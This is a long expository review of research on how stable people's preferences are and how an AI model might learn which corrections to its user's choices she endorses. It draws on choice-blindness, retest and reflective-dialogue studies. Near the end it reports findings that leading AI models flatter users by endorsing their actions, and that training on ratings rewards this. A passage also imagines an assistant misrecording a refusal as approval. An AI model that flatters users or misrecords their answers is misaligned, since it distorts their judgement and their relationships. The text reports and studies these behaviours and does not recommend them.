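Suppose a participant gives two points for each child and one for each year of waiting. Patient A has two children and has waited three years, and Patient B has one child and has waited five. Both score 7, so the difficulty is 0, the highest possible. If B had waited only one year, A would lead by 7 to 3 and the difficulty would be −4. Participants were less stable on pairs that were more difficult for them by this measure, and those who considered many features were less stable than those who relied on a few.

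Response stability covers only the six repeated pairs. To use the rest of the data, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They then had the models from two of her sessions predict her choices in the same 10,000 random pairs. Model stability is the models' agreement beyond what chance would produce:

model stability = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

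Here p_obs is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and p_exp is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Model stability was slightly lower for sessions that were further apart.

Low model stability may partly reflect error in fitting the models rather than a change in how a person decides. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two earlier studies that ran up to ten sessions over two weeks and analysed the answers of 19 and 52 people. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on about 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the roughly 75% for models of different people. But models fitted to answers generated by a fixed rule agreed on only about 88% of pairs, because sixty answers are too few to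 pin down even a perfectly consistent rule. More than half of the apparent disagreement within a person could therefore come from the fitting, and Keswani and colleagues' measure presumably has the same weakness.

The repeated pairs in these earlier studies don't have this problem. On pairs that divided the participants, people gave their usual answer 85% to 90% of the time, compared with about 99% on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Carelessness doesn't explain the difference well. In the larger study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over their unusual answers than their usual ones, for example 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair. Some people may have been nearly indifferent between the patients, in which case giving different answers on different days need not be a mistake.

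### What asking again can fix

Suppose Ruth usually says yes when the assistant asks whether it should ignore her late-night clicks. Suppose also that she departs from this answer 15% of the time, at random, and that each answer is independent of the others. Two of her answers agree if both are usual or both are unusual:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745

So her answers in two sessions would match only 74.5% of the time. An assistant that always predicted her usual answer would be right 85% of the time, and more training could not improve on that.

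The assistant could instead ask five times and take the majority. This gives her usual answer if she departs from it no more than twice:

0.85⁵ + 5 × 0.15 × 0.85⁴ + 10 × 0.15² × 0.85³ ≈ 0.973

The benefit depends heavily on how often she wavers:

| How often she departs from her usual answer | Two answers agree | Majority of three is her usual answer | Majority of five is her usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
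| 5% | 90.5% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| 15% | 74.5% | 93.9% | 97.3% |
| 40% | 52.0% | 64.8% | 68.3% |

Repetition works well for moderate noise but does little for questions on which she is nearly undecided.

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) reports a study of 288 people, mostly British, who rated whether someone should cause one death to save five people in each of six dilemmas, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. On average, 14% of people crossed the midpoint of the scale, with a range of 8% to 20% across dilemmas. This is close to the kidney results, but it measures how often people switched between two answers, not how often they departed from their usual answer. By the same arithmetic as before, if everyone had the same tendency to waver, a 14% switching rate would mean departing from one's usual answer only about 8% of the time (2 ×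 0.076 × 0.924 ≈ 0.14). By this estimate, judgements about the dilemmas were steadier than judgements about the controversial kidney pairs, though it leaves out people who moved to or from the exact midpoint.

Ratings of AI answers may be less steady. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI responses again after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. That corresponds to people departing from their usual preference in about 20% of comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers then tested their models only on the strong preferences, which was sensible for their purpose. The figures are rough because they come from only ten people and 75 comparisons.

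But an assistant that ignored every weak preference would lose useful information. Boerstler and colleagues point out that difficult cases are the most informative about how a person weighs one thing against another. A choice Ruth found hard would show most clearly how large a pension she would give up for a good night's sleep.

Instability also limits how well a model can predict people. Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the middle of each stability measure and compared the 153 who were unstable on both with the 147 who were stable on both. Models that were each trained on one person's answers had error rates up to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but this model made more errors for every group. Some of the extra error is unavoidable, like the 15% in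 Ruth's case. But for most of the sessions used to train a model, predictions for the unstable people also got worse as more time passed, which constant random noise would not cause.

The calculation for Ruth assumed that her answers were independent. If the assistant asked her five times in one bad evening, the same mood could affect all five answers, and the majority would be little more reliable than a single answer. Her answers might also follow a pattern. If she says yes every morning and no every night, her response stability is 0.5, the lowest possible, although anyone who knew the hour could predict her answer perfectly. The result of a majority vote would depend on when the assistant had asked.

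### Noise or a change of mind

Suppose the assistant asks Ruth once a month whether next year's savings should go into cash or shares. She says cash three times, then shares twice. Most of her answers favor cash, and her response stability is 0.6, the same as if she had alternated between the two. But she may have changed her mind in the fourth month, in which case the majority answer is out of date.

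The order of her answers is only weak evidence of this. Three answers of one kind and two of the other can come in ten orders, two of which contain a single switch. Random wavering would therefore produce a single switch in a fifth of such records. More answers would help, though they would not show whether she had a good reason to change.

To look for reasoned changes, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third session, which 241 validly completed. A reasoned change should usually last, but people who had switched sides on a dilemma between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of switching in the third as people who hadn't. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their minds about any dilemma after thinking about it or discussing it, and they accounted for about a fifth of the switches. Most of the other switches look like wavering, though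 people may have forgotten what changed their minds.

People sometimes rate AI answers inconsistently because they have hardly any preference about them. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which the same person gave different scores to identical exchanges in PRISM, a dataset of people's chatbot ratings. The researchers judged that 57% of the cases were "non-attitudes", where nobody could be expected to have a stable opinion, such as a chatbot replying "Hi there!" to "Hello". In another 32%, people seemed to have constructed a preference on the spot, and different ways of judging the answer could reasonably conflict. They classed only one case as a genuine preference that had changed. Averaging the scores for "Hi there!" would give a more precise number, but it still wouldn't measure anything the rater cared about.

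Some changes in people's preferences may be improvements. Many of Keswani and colleagues' steadier participants relied more and more on the one feature they considered most important. They may have been getting tired, in which case their early answers deserve more weight, or working out what they thought, in which case their later answers do. Their choices fit both explanations, so the researchers recommend collecting people's reasons as well.

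Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced their choices. On these ratings, the people with the most stable answers gave the least accurate accounts of their own choices, apparently because they overstated how many features they had used. The difference was only just statistically significant, and two other measures of self-report showed no reliable difference.

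### Defending an answer you never gave

People can also give reasons for views they did not express. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a paper form. When participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a hidden slip of paper had come away, which reversed the meaning of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should not monitor everyone's email to fight crime would now appear to have agreed that it should.

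In a test of "choice blindness", the failure to notice that a recorded choice is not the one you made, researchers reversed some of the participants' recorded answers. Participants noticed just under half of the reversals, including those they said only afterwards had seemed wrong, and 69% accepted at least one. At least once, 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view, according to three judges who did not know that view. People with stronger opinions on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but nearly a third of reversals went unnoticed even when the original answer was at the very end of the scale.

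Participants may have trusted the form over their memory and then tried to make sense of its answers, without changing their minds. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) therefore tested whether the effect lasts. Using a tablet, they secretly moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale, and participants corrected only about half of these changes. When 140 people rated the same issues again a week later, their views had shifted towards the false answers. The shift was considerably larger among those who had explained the false answers than among those who had only confirmed them. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people.

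Suppose Ruth refuses a correction, but the assistant records that she approved it and asks her the next day why she did. If she doesn't notice the error, giving reasons for approving could make her more favorable to the correction. The assistant might then ask her again whether she approves, get a yes, and treat it as confirmation that its record was right.

*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) suggests limits to the effect. Altered answers did not change people's voting intentions in Argentina, though they had in Sweden. Participants were less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so they seem to have kept some of their original view.

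The effect extends to people who rate AI text. In an experiment described in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 online raters chose between pairs of AI responses. The researchers later showed each rater four rejected responses as if the rater had chosen them, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Some who missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, but a company collecting only the choices would not see those reasons. The raters had little at stake and the text was unfamiliar, so people might well notice more swaps in decisions about their own lives.

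### Being told what you care about

An assistant could influence Ruth's considered answers just by describing her to herself. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) told people that an AI had worked out what they cared about when allocating kidneys. The researchers had actually assigned the descriptions at random, telling some participants that they cared about life expectancy and others that they cared about how many dependents a patient had.

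The evidence that this changed people's judgements is weak. In the first experiment, with 91 people, the false description had no detectable effect. In the second, with 322, it came before people made any choices. Those whom the "AI" had described as favouring life expectancy chose the patient expected to live longer in 56% of pairs, compared with 45% among people who received no description, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the third, with 369, the figures were 45% and 40% (p = 0.15). Descriptions that mentioned dependents had no clear effect in any experiment.

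Only a human label had a clear effect. When the description supposedly came from a test by "expert psychologists", people chose the longer-lived patient in 60% of pairs, compared with the same 40%. The word "expert" may have caused the difference. Like the surveys of reflection procedures, these experiments predate ChatGPT.

Some participants in the second experiment also said whether they agreed with the description before choosing. Among those told they favoured life expectancy, people who agreed chose the patient expected to live longer in 69% of pairs, compared with 19% for people who disagreed. Chan and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this exploratory comparison, and suggest that people who rejected the description may have chosen against it. A simpler explanation is that many people already knew what they cared about, so their reaction to a random description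 revealed it. If so, Ruth's answer to "Is this what you care about?" could be useful even when the assistant's guess is wrong.

### Thirteen years later

An assistant might serve someone for much longer than two weeks. One of the longest studies of what people ideally want is about romantic partners. In *Stability and Change of Individual Differences in Ideal Partner Preferences*, Driebe, Stern and colleagues (2023) traced 204 people from a 2006 speed-dating study in Berlin. About 13 years after that study, they again rated the importance of 58 characteristics in an ideal partner. The researchers grouped these into eight dimensions, such as warmth, attractiveness and status.

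People who had cared more than others about a given dimension in 2006 still tended to, with an average correlation of 0.42. Each person's overall pattern of priorities was more stable, at 0.73, but this is partly because nearly everyone values trustworthiness above wealth. After the researchers removed the pattern people shared, the correlation was 0.53.

Most of the change may come early. Driebe and colleagues cite other studies that found correlations between earlier and later answers of about 0.85 after three weeks, 0.65 after five months and between 0.35 and 0.51 after three years. These studies had different participants and questions, so their results can't be treated as a single trend. But the drop below a perfect correlation within three weeks is probably mostly noise, since few people's ideals change that fast.

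Life events may explain some of the later change. Among people who had no children in 2006, ideals were less stable for those who had since had a child or wanted one (0.32) than for the others (0.54). Family orientation also became more important to the first group. An assistant that held a new parent to her earlier ideals would be relying on what she described under different circumstances.

People had little insight into how their ideals had changed. Driebe and colleagues reminded participants of when they had first taken part and asked how much more or less important each dimension had become. The correlation between perceived and actual change averaged only 0.20, with a range of 0.09 to 0.45. People were most accurate about family orientation. They tended to think that status had become less important to them, when on average it had become slightly more important.

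The true level of insight is probably somewhat higher than 0.20, because both sets of ratings contain noise, the difference between them contains even more, and only a single question measured how much people thought they had changed. Still, if the assistant asked Ruth whether she felt the same about her savings as she did ten years ago, her answer would be a poor substitute for a record of what she said then.

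### Retesting an endorsement

None of these studies asked people on separate occasions whether they endorsed the same correction to their own preferences. The Bonn experiment on choice axioms came closest, since subjects judged each rule at the beginning and end. But they reviewed their own choices in between, so a changed judgment could reflect what they had learned.

Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* reports that people's judgements about items on two general moral questionnaires were about as stable as their judgements about particular dilemmas. This gives some reason to doubt that endorsements are steadier than everyday choices because they are more general. However, people are steadier on easy questions, and whether to endorse "ignore what I click after eleven" may be an easier question than who should get a kidney.

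Researchers could test the stability of considered preferences directly by recruiting 400 people who agree to share records of their news reading and screen time. In five sessions over two weeks, and once more after six months, participants would choose what to read and say whether they wanted a recommender to apply certain corrections to their choices. One correction might discount late-night clicks, and another might remove the extra pull of alarming headlines. To identify people who approve of everything, the researchers should include a few corrections that hardly anyone would want on reflection, such as ignoring only the choices made when well rested.

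The researchers would ask the questions at random times of day but always in the same words, so that differences in wording could not explain changes in answers. They would ask for reasons only at the end, because explaining an answer can make people hold it more firmly. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, the corrections they had approved would take effect after the first two weeks. In the final session, the researchers could check whether these participants still endorsed the corrections after living with them, and use the other half to measure how much endorsements change without that experience.

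The researchers would mainly compare the stability of people's endorsements with the stability of the choices those endorsements are meant to correct. If people departed from their usual endorsement 8% of the time and from their usual choice of article 20% of the time, endorsements would at least give a recommender a steadier target. If both figures were 20%, correcting the choices would replace one noisy signal with an equally noisy one. With 400 people, the researchers could estimate a switching rate of around 25% between two sessions to within about four percentage points, which is enough to distinguish these two results.

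## How can an AI find out which corrections a person wants?

An assistant has to find out which corrections Ruth endorses before it can check whether her endorsements last. It could infer them from her choices, ask her for written instructions, or discuss them with her. It could also model how she judges things and predict what she would think if she were better informed or less tired. Researchers have worked on all of these methods, but mostly to predict people's choices or to decide how a chatbot should behave, so their results are only indirect evidence about which corrections Ruth would want.

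### Showing and telling

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared past choices with written instructions. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The subjects could win money through the agent's choices, so they had a reason to write good instructions. Each subject then made 13 new choices without knowing the researchers would compare these choices with the agents' predictions.

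| What the agent knew about the person | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| A description that an AI wrote from her 13 past choices | 73% |
| Her 13 past choices | 74% |

The past choices were slightly but reliably better than the instructions. Two past choices were enough to match the instructions if they came from the harder problems or from problems like Allais's.

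Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to people's difficulty putting their preferences into words. Subjects could look back at their choices while they wrote, but their instructions averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's descriptions of the same choices. Both agents were less accurate for people who often reversed their preferences in the way Allais described, and the drop was larger for the agent with the instructions.

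Subjects also chose which of the two sources an agent should use on their behalf. When one source produced a more accurate agent, 56% of subjects chose it, which is not reliably better than a coin toss. Ruth may therefore be a poor judge of whether her assistant would learn more by watching her or by reading her instructions.

But accuracy here means agreement with what people later chose, and they may not have endorsed those choices. Suppose Ruth chooses 100 times between a careful story and a furious one. She picks the careful story 70 times, always in the morning, and the furious one 30 times, always late at night. In the morning, she disowns all 30 furious choices. A model that predicts every choice scores 100%, and a model that always predicts the careful story scores 70%. A designer who compared the two on accuracy would keep the first, though the second matches what she endorses. Recommenders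 trained on people's ideal ratings avoid this problem, but someone has to ask people for those ratings.

Written instructions might even score badly because they are closer to what a person endorses. Someone who writes "don't gamble on long shots" and then gambles on one may have described how she would like to choose. The AI's descriptions would not differ from behavior in this way, because the AI wrote them from what people did. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that when stated and revealed preferences diverge, for example because of present bias, it may be unclear which are the true ones.

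The cases where the two sources disagree could still be useful to an assistant. In this experiment, the agents made different predictions about 25% of the choices. When given both sources, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions in 67% of these conflicts, while one running on GPT-5.4 followed them in only 49% of its own conflicts. An assistant with both kinds of information about Ruth would also favour one by default, and she might never know which. It would do better to ask her about some of the conflicts.

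### Thinking it over with a machine

Ruth may not have an answer ready when the assistant asks. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that helps a person work out what she means by a value, such as respect, before a language model applies it for her. The dialogue has six steps:

1. The system sorts examples of an agent's behaviour into clusters and shows the user a typical one from each, so that she sees a varied set.
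2. She says whether each example is respectful, and why.
3. A language model guesses which features of the behaviour she is relying on and suggests others she could consider.
4. She responds to the guesses and suggestions. If her view has changed, she judges the examples again.
5. The system looks through further examples for the one it is least sure about and asks her to judge and explain it.
6. A language model receives the whole conversation and uses it to judge new behaviour on her behalf.

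In the fifth step, the system measures its uncertainty about an example by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two possible verdicts:

uncertainty = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, the uncertainty is 0.90. If they are 0.95 and 0.05, the uncertainty is 0.10, and the system would probably learn little from the user's verdict.

Blair and colleagues tested the system on people from the University of Waterloo. In the first study, 21 participants judged whether a blue figure behaved respectfully as it gathered apples among its neighbours' orchards. In the second, 9 participants decided whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid harming someone. After the dialogue, each participant labelled 50 cases, and the researchers used 20 of these to test the models. The baseline was a similar system that used people's explanations of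 selected examples but left out the reflective dialogue.

| Accuracy on a person's own labels | Respect in the orchard | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small model trained on 30 of her labels | 59% | 79% |
| Small model trained on 30 labels from every participant | 48% | 77% |

The orchard accuracy scores weight respectful and disrespectful cases equally, so guessing would score 50%. The model trained on everyone's labels did no better because participants meant such different things by respect. One considered only whether the character stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features.

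The dialogue beat the baseline in both studies, though the second result is only borderline, with nine participants. For the car, thirty plain labels worked better than the dialogue and were probably quicker to collect. The dialogue took 18 minutes on average, while 30 labels would have taken about 7 minutes at the pace participants labelled the 50 cases. The system ran on GPT-3.5, so the same dialogue might well work better with a current model.

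It is harder to tell whether the dialogue uncovered people's values or changed them. Several participants revised their definition of respect after the system suggested features they had not considered. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may be. But participants labelled the test cases after the dialogue, so any suggestion they accepted would have influenced both the model and the labels used to test it. Having some participants label the cases before the dialogue would show how much of the improvement depends on this influence.

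### Asking which value is wiser

People could also say which changes in someone's values they would count as progress. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with 500 Americans, representative in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl's request for advice about an abortion, a parent's question about a son who refused to do his homework, or a question about what weapons the January 6 rioters had used.

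GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. If she gave a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices she had made herself and what she had paid attention to. It turned her answers into a "values card", a short list of things she pays attention to in such choices and considers part of living well. If you are choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, you need to know whether it is open and whether it suits an intimate conversation, but only the second would belong on the card.

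In the second stage, participants read stories, also written by GPT-4, about people who had moved from one value to another, and said whether each person had become wiser. The researchers define value A as wiser than value B in a given context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there. This could be because A clarifies what really mattered about B, or because it balances B against other things that matter.

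When a majority agreed that moving from one value to another made someone wiser, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows form a "moral graph". The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, the algorithm Google developed for web pages, which gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a highly ranked value. If participants judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, both judgements therefore count in favour of D.

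The graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, and the median participant took 15 minutes. Klingefjord and colleagues showed people where their own value had ended up, next to one that others considered wiser and one that others considered less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. Some evidence also suggested that the ranking reflects relevant experience. Women who had had or considered an abortion mentioned "informed autonomy" most often. As more judgements came in, that value rose in the PageRank order but fell slightly in a simple count of votes.

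However, GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The judgements contained only one small circle, which may mean that participants had a consistent idea of what was wiser, but could also happen if they agreed with every story and GPT-4 usually told each change in one direction. A simple control, similar to the reversed rules in the Ohio experiment on choice axioms, would be to tell some participants the same story backwards. Participants may also have called people wiser for adopting the participants' own values, as observers do when they judge someone's true self. Klingefjord and colleagues list GPT-4's influence among their method's limitations, and they had not yet trained a model on the graph.

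Ruth's assistant could use the same kind of question without the collective ranking. It might describe someone who used to choose news by how strongly it made her feel, and now chooses it by whether she can act on it. If Ruth thought that person had become wiser, and wanted to make the same change, the assistant would have guidance about stories that neither it nor Ruth had seen.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument for recording values as well as preferences. A ranking of options looks the same whether it comes from ambition, addiction or social pressure. Economists have proposed "laundering" preferences to remove such influences, but somebody has to decide what counts as full information and which conditions disqualify a choice. The preferences themselves don't contain the answer. Even choosing what to ask takes a theory of value.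 To learn whether someone cares about integrity, you might ask her to choose between telling the truth and being kind, but you would already need to understand integrity to know that this question would help.

They therefore propose "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value and represent how values support or improve on each other. Their main worked example is the moral graph, whose three creators are all core contributors to the paper. If a person wished for "healthy living", an assistant using such a model would find out whether they meant vitality and joy in exercise or better test results.

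Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical and leave open how to tell whether an assistant is helping someone think or subtly manipulating them. The restrictions are also themselves a kind of correction. A designer's model that treats anger as a passing impulse may leave out Ruth's anger at injustice, although she might consider that anger part of living well.

### Predicting a better judgement

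*How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, by the philosophers Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, describes a surgeon who had to decide at three in the morning which of his patients would get a kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some more than others. The paper proposes an AI that would learn from such a surgeon's judgements in hundreds of cases and predict what he would say if he were not ignorant, confused or biased. If the AI disagreed with him, he would have a reason to think again, but he would still make the decision.

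To build it, researchers would first ask the public and doctors which features of patients should and should not affect who gets a kidney. After clarifying the list, filling gaps and checking it with new participants, they would construct pairs of patients in which the features conflict. They would then fit a model to each person's choices. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg prefer choices to direct questions at this stage because people seem better at naming the features that matter than at saying how much each should count. A further set of experiments would estimate the corrections:

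- Ignorance: researchers give people different amounts of information and measure how their judgements change. If a person considers the new information relevant, her informed judgement replaces the earlier one.
- Confusion: they describe the patients by three, six or nine features. If someone gives a feature great weight only when there are nine, the complexity may have confused her.
- Bias: they hide features that people agree should not count, such as race. They then check whether the model still favours one group because of something correlated with race, such as a postcode, and adjust for it.

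Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they have not tested all of these ideas, and they concede that confusion may be hard to distinguish from reasonable sensitivity to context. Another difficulty is that the judgements to be corrected vary from day to day.

Applying average effects to one person would be risky too. Suppose 40% of savers choose shares before they see the figures on inflation and crashes, and 60% do afterwards. Perhaps 20% of savers switched to shares and nobody switched away, or perhaps 35% switched to shares and 15% switched to cash. The average effect is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how the figures would affect Ruth's choice. The assistant could show her the figures instead.

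The proposal is supposed to avoid imposing outside standards, since people themselves criticize judgements that rest on ignorance, confusion or bias. That is a good reason to offer the corrections, but the assistant would still have to ask Ruth about each one. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note that people criticize these influences mainly in others. Many people also approve of some biases, such as optimism about a task or loyalty to a friend.

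Researchers at Duke University are developing a tool that would rely more on the user's own corrections. Schaich Borg calls it a "moral GPS" in *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*. When the user is calm and has time to think, she would train and correct a model of her moral views that is simple enough for her to understand. Later, the tool would show her what her "calm, rested, and thoughtful self" would think is right and point out decisions that don't fit that judgment.

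This would suit Ruth's news feed better than her savings, since her fear of shares is still there in the morning. A calm person may also underestimate how frightening a crash would feel, which would make her advice worse.

The adviser proposed in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) would start from principles instead of judgements about cases. The user could say that she cares about animal welfare, for example, or answer questions until the software had worked out a set of rules for her. The adviser would then gather the facts and rank her options by how well they met her standards. Its advice would always be conditional on her principles.

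Giubilini and Savulescu want the adviser to be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, partly because fearing an outcome makes people think it more probable than it is. If Ruth told it that she wanted to provide for her old age, it might recommend shares and ignore her dread, unless she thought to list sleeping well among her aims. A model fitted to her choices would reflect how much she gives up for a good night's sleep, but its designer would have to decide whether to remove that weight as a distortion.

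| Method | What the person supplies | What the AI produces | What the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices or instructions (Ellis and Huang) | Past choices, or a short text | A prediction of her next choice | Whether she made that choice |
| Reflective dialogue (Blair and colleagues) | Verdicts on examples, with reasons | Verdicts on new behaviour by her standard | Whether she gave the same verdicts |
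| Moral graph (Klingefjord and colleagues) | An interview, and judgements of which value is wiser | A ranking of values for each context | Whether people felt represented and thought the result fair |
| Corrected judgements (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg) | Choices between patients, with varied information | A prediction of her informed, unbiased judgement | Which features people consider relevant |
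| Moral GPS (Schaich Borg) | Training and corrections while calm | What her calm self would think | Still in development |
| Moral adviser (Giubilini and Savulescu) | Principles | A ranking of her options | Only a proposal |

The moral graph study comes closest to testing endorsement, because participants said whether they accepted the result. But they were judging how a chatbot should advise strangers, and nobody asked them whether an AI should correct their own preferences in the same way.

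### One word, several requests

If Ruth's assistant asks her an open question about what she wants, it may misunderstand her answer. The PRISM survey asked participants from 75 countries to imagine instructing an AI and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should always behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* analyses 1,500 replies to this question.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. But some people wanted the AI to present all sides so they could form their own opinions, while others wanted it to rely on expert consensus. A smaller group wanted the truth even when it was unpopular, and some of them objected to "political correctness". One answer to a disputed question could hardly satisfy them all. "Honesty" is just as ambiguous in Klingefjord and colleagues' example values cards. On one card it means watching for the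 limits of the evidence, on another choosing words that nobody will misread, and on a third saying only what feels true to oneself.

The replies averaged 40 words, so they probably contain whatever came to mind first. They were also hard to interpret. Two people who independently coded a sample for the values it expressed agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49 out of 1.

Many participants attached conditions, such as that the AI avoid something unless the user asked for it. The question had invited them to distinguish between contexts, so they might not have done this unprompted. 18% objected to an AI that was biased or tried to influence its users, and some said it should leave decisions to the human. Such people might refuse every correction that changes more than the information they have.

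Ruth could tell her assistant to "keep me calm" and mean that she wants fewer angry stories, but the assistant might conclude that it should keep her from investing in shares and stop mentioning her mother's lease.

### A questionnaire for Ruth

A short questionnaire could avoid some of these problems by naming one correction at a time. The assistant should give it to Ruth in the morning, before it has changed anything, and show her the relevant facts first. For the news, it would list what she opened last month in the mornings and late at night. For her savings, it would show figures on inflation and past crashes. For her mother's care, it would show how often her brother kept his promises last year. Ruth might expect him to keep eight out of ten, for example, when he kept only five. Every question would also allow the answer "not sure".

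**Impulse**

1. Late at night, should the assistant rank stories by what you choose in the morning? (Yes / No / Only on nights I pick in advance)
2. In the morning, should it rank stories by what you choose late at night? (Yes / No)

**Fear**

3. If your savings were in shares and lost a third of their value, how would you sleep over the next month? (As usual / Somewhat worse / Much worse)
4. Suppose you would go on worrying just as much. Should the assistant still recommend investments as if you were not worried? (Yes / No)
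5. Would you like help to become less worried about shares, if you could stop at any time? (Yes / No)

**Bias**

6. When the assistant plans your mother's care, which figure should it use for your brother's promises? (Eight in ten / Five in ten / Something in between)
7. Do you want it to remind you of last year's figure before you ring him? (Yes / No)

If Ruth says yes to both of the first two questions, she may be approving whatever the assistant suggests. The assistant should then explain both questions again before acting on either answer.

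The fourth question is whether the assistant may ignore her fear and the fifth, separately, is whether she wants to lose it. Likewise, the sixth is which odds the assistant should plan with, and the seventh is whether she wants to hear them.

The wording could still influence her, so the assistant could repeat the questionnaire a few weeks later, replacing "as if you were not worried" with "as a calmer investor would". A different answer might mean that the wording matters or that she has changed her mind.

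Before acting on a yes, the assistant should show her what the correction would do, using a case where it makes a large difference. For the first question, it could show her the same evening's feed with and without the correction. If she prefers the uncorrected feed, she may have misunderstood the question, or she may care about one of the stories the correction removed for a reason the assistant didn't know. The assistant should ask her which it is before changing the feed.

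## What happens when an AI is trained on endorsed preferences?

The assistant would use Ruth's answers to the questionnaire to decide how to serve her. The company behind it might also combine her answers with other customers' to train the underlying model. This creates a new difficulty, because training strengthens whatever behaviour wins approval, and a model can win approval without serving people's considered preferences. Most of the relevant studies used other kinds of approval, such as ratings of a chatbot's advice, so they are only indirect evidence of what training on endorsed corrections would do.

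### Learning from comparisons

A language model first learns to predict text. To turn it into an assistant, developers have relied heavily on human comparisons:

1. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score.
3. They adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

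The second step requires an assumption about how people choose. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the usual one, which is that people tend to pick whatever is worth more to them but make random errors. For two answers, A and B:

P(A chosen) = exp(βU_A) / (exp(βU_A) + exp(βU_B))

U is what an answer is worth to the rater, and β is how reliably she picks the better one. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and she makes fewer errors as β increases.

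Suppose raters pick a flattering answer over a frank one 70% of the time. With β set to 1, the formula gives the flattering answer a value ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. The formula allows for random errors but not for a weakness that raters share, so it counts their liking for flattery as part of the answer's value. More ratings reduce the random error from people's unstable answers, but they only measure the shared weakness more precisely.

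Raters also usually judge an answer before it has had any consequences. For example, Ruth would approve a draft message to her brother before he had read it.

### Flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that, on average, 11 leading AI models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong.

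The researchers then tested the effects of flattery on 2,405 Americans. In two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their conduct. In a third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those who talked to the flattering one were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise make amends. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

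The effects on people's judgement were larger in the imagined disputes. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no difference to these effects, nor did believing that a person had written it.

There was no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people often took neutral replies as approval, so some of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people more apologetic. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, and some participants may have been right to feel vindicated. The imagined disputes are better evidence of distorted judgement, because forum readers had already judged the person whose part the participants played to be in the wrong. But flattery doesn't always entrench people's views, since the conversations in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* made people's choices less polarized.

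People gave better ratings to the replies that made them less willing to make amends, which is worrying if a model is trained on those ratings. If Ruth complains that her brother never helps, the model would have learned to agree with her. She might enjoy the conversation and put off talking to him for another month.

### Approval now and regret later

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI, for signs that people regretted what they had approved. The conversations came from one week in December 2025. The researchers used AI models to identify conversations that could give people false beliefs, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their own values. They did not use the more obvious method of asking people again some weeks later.

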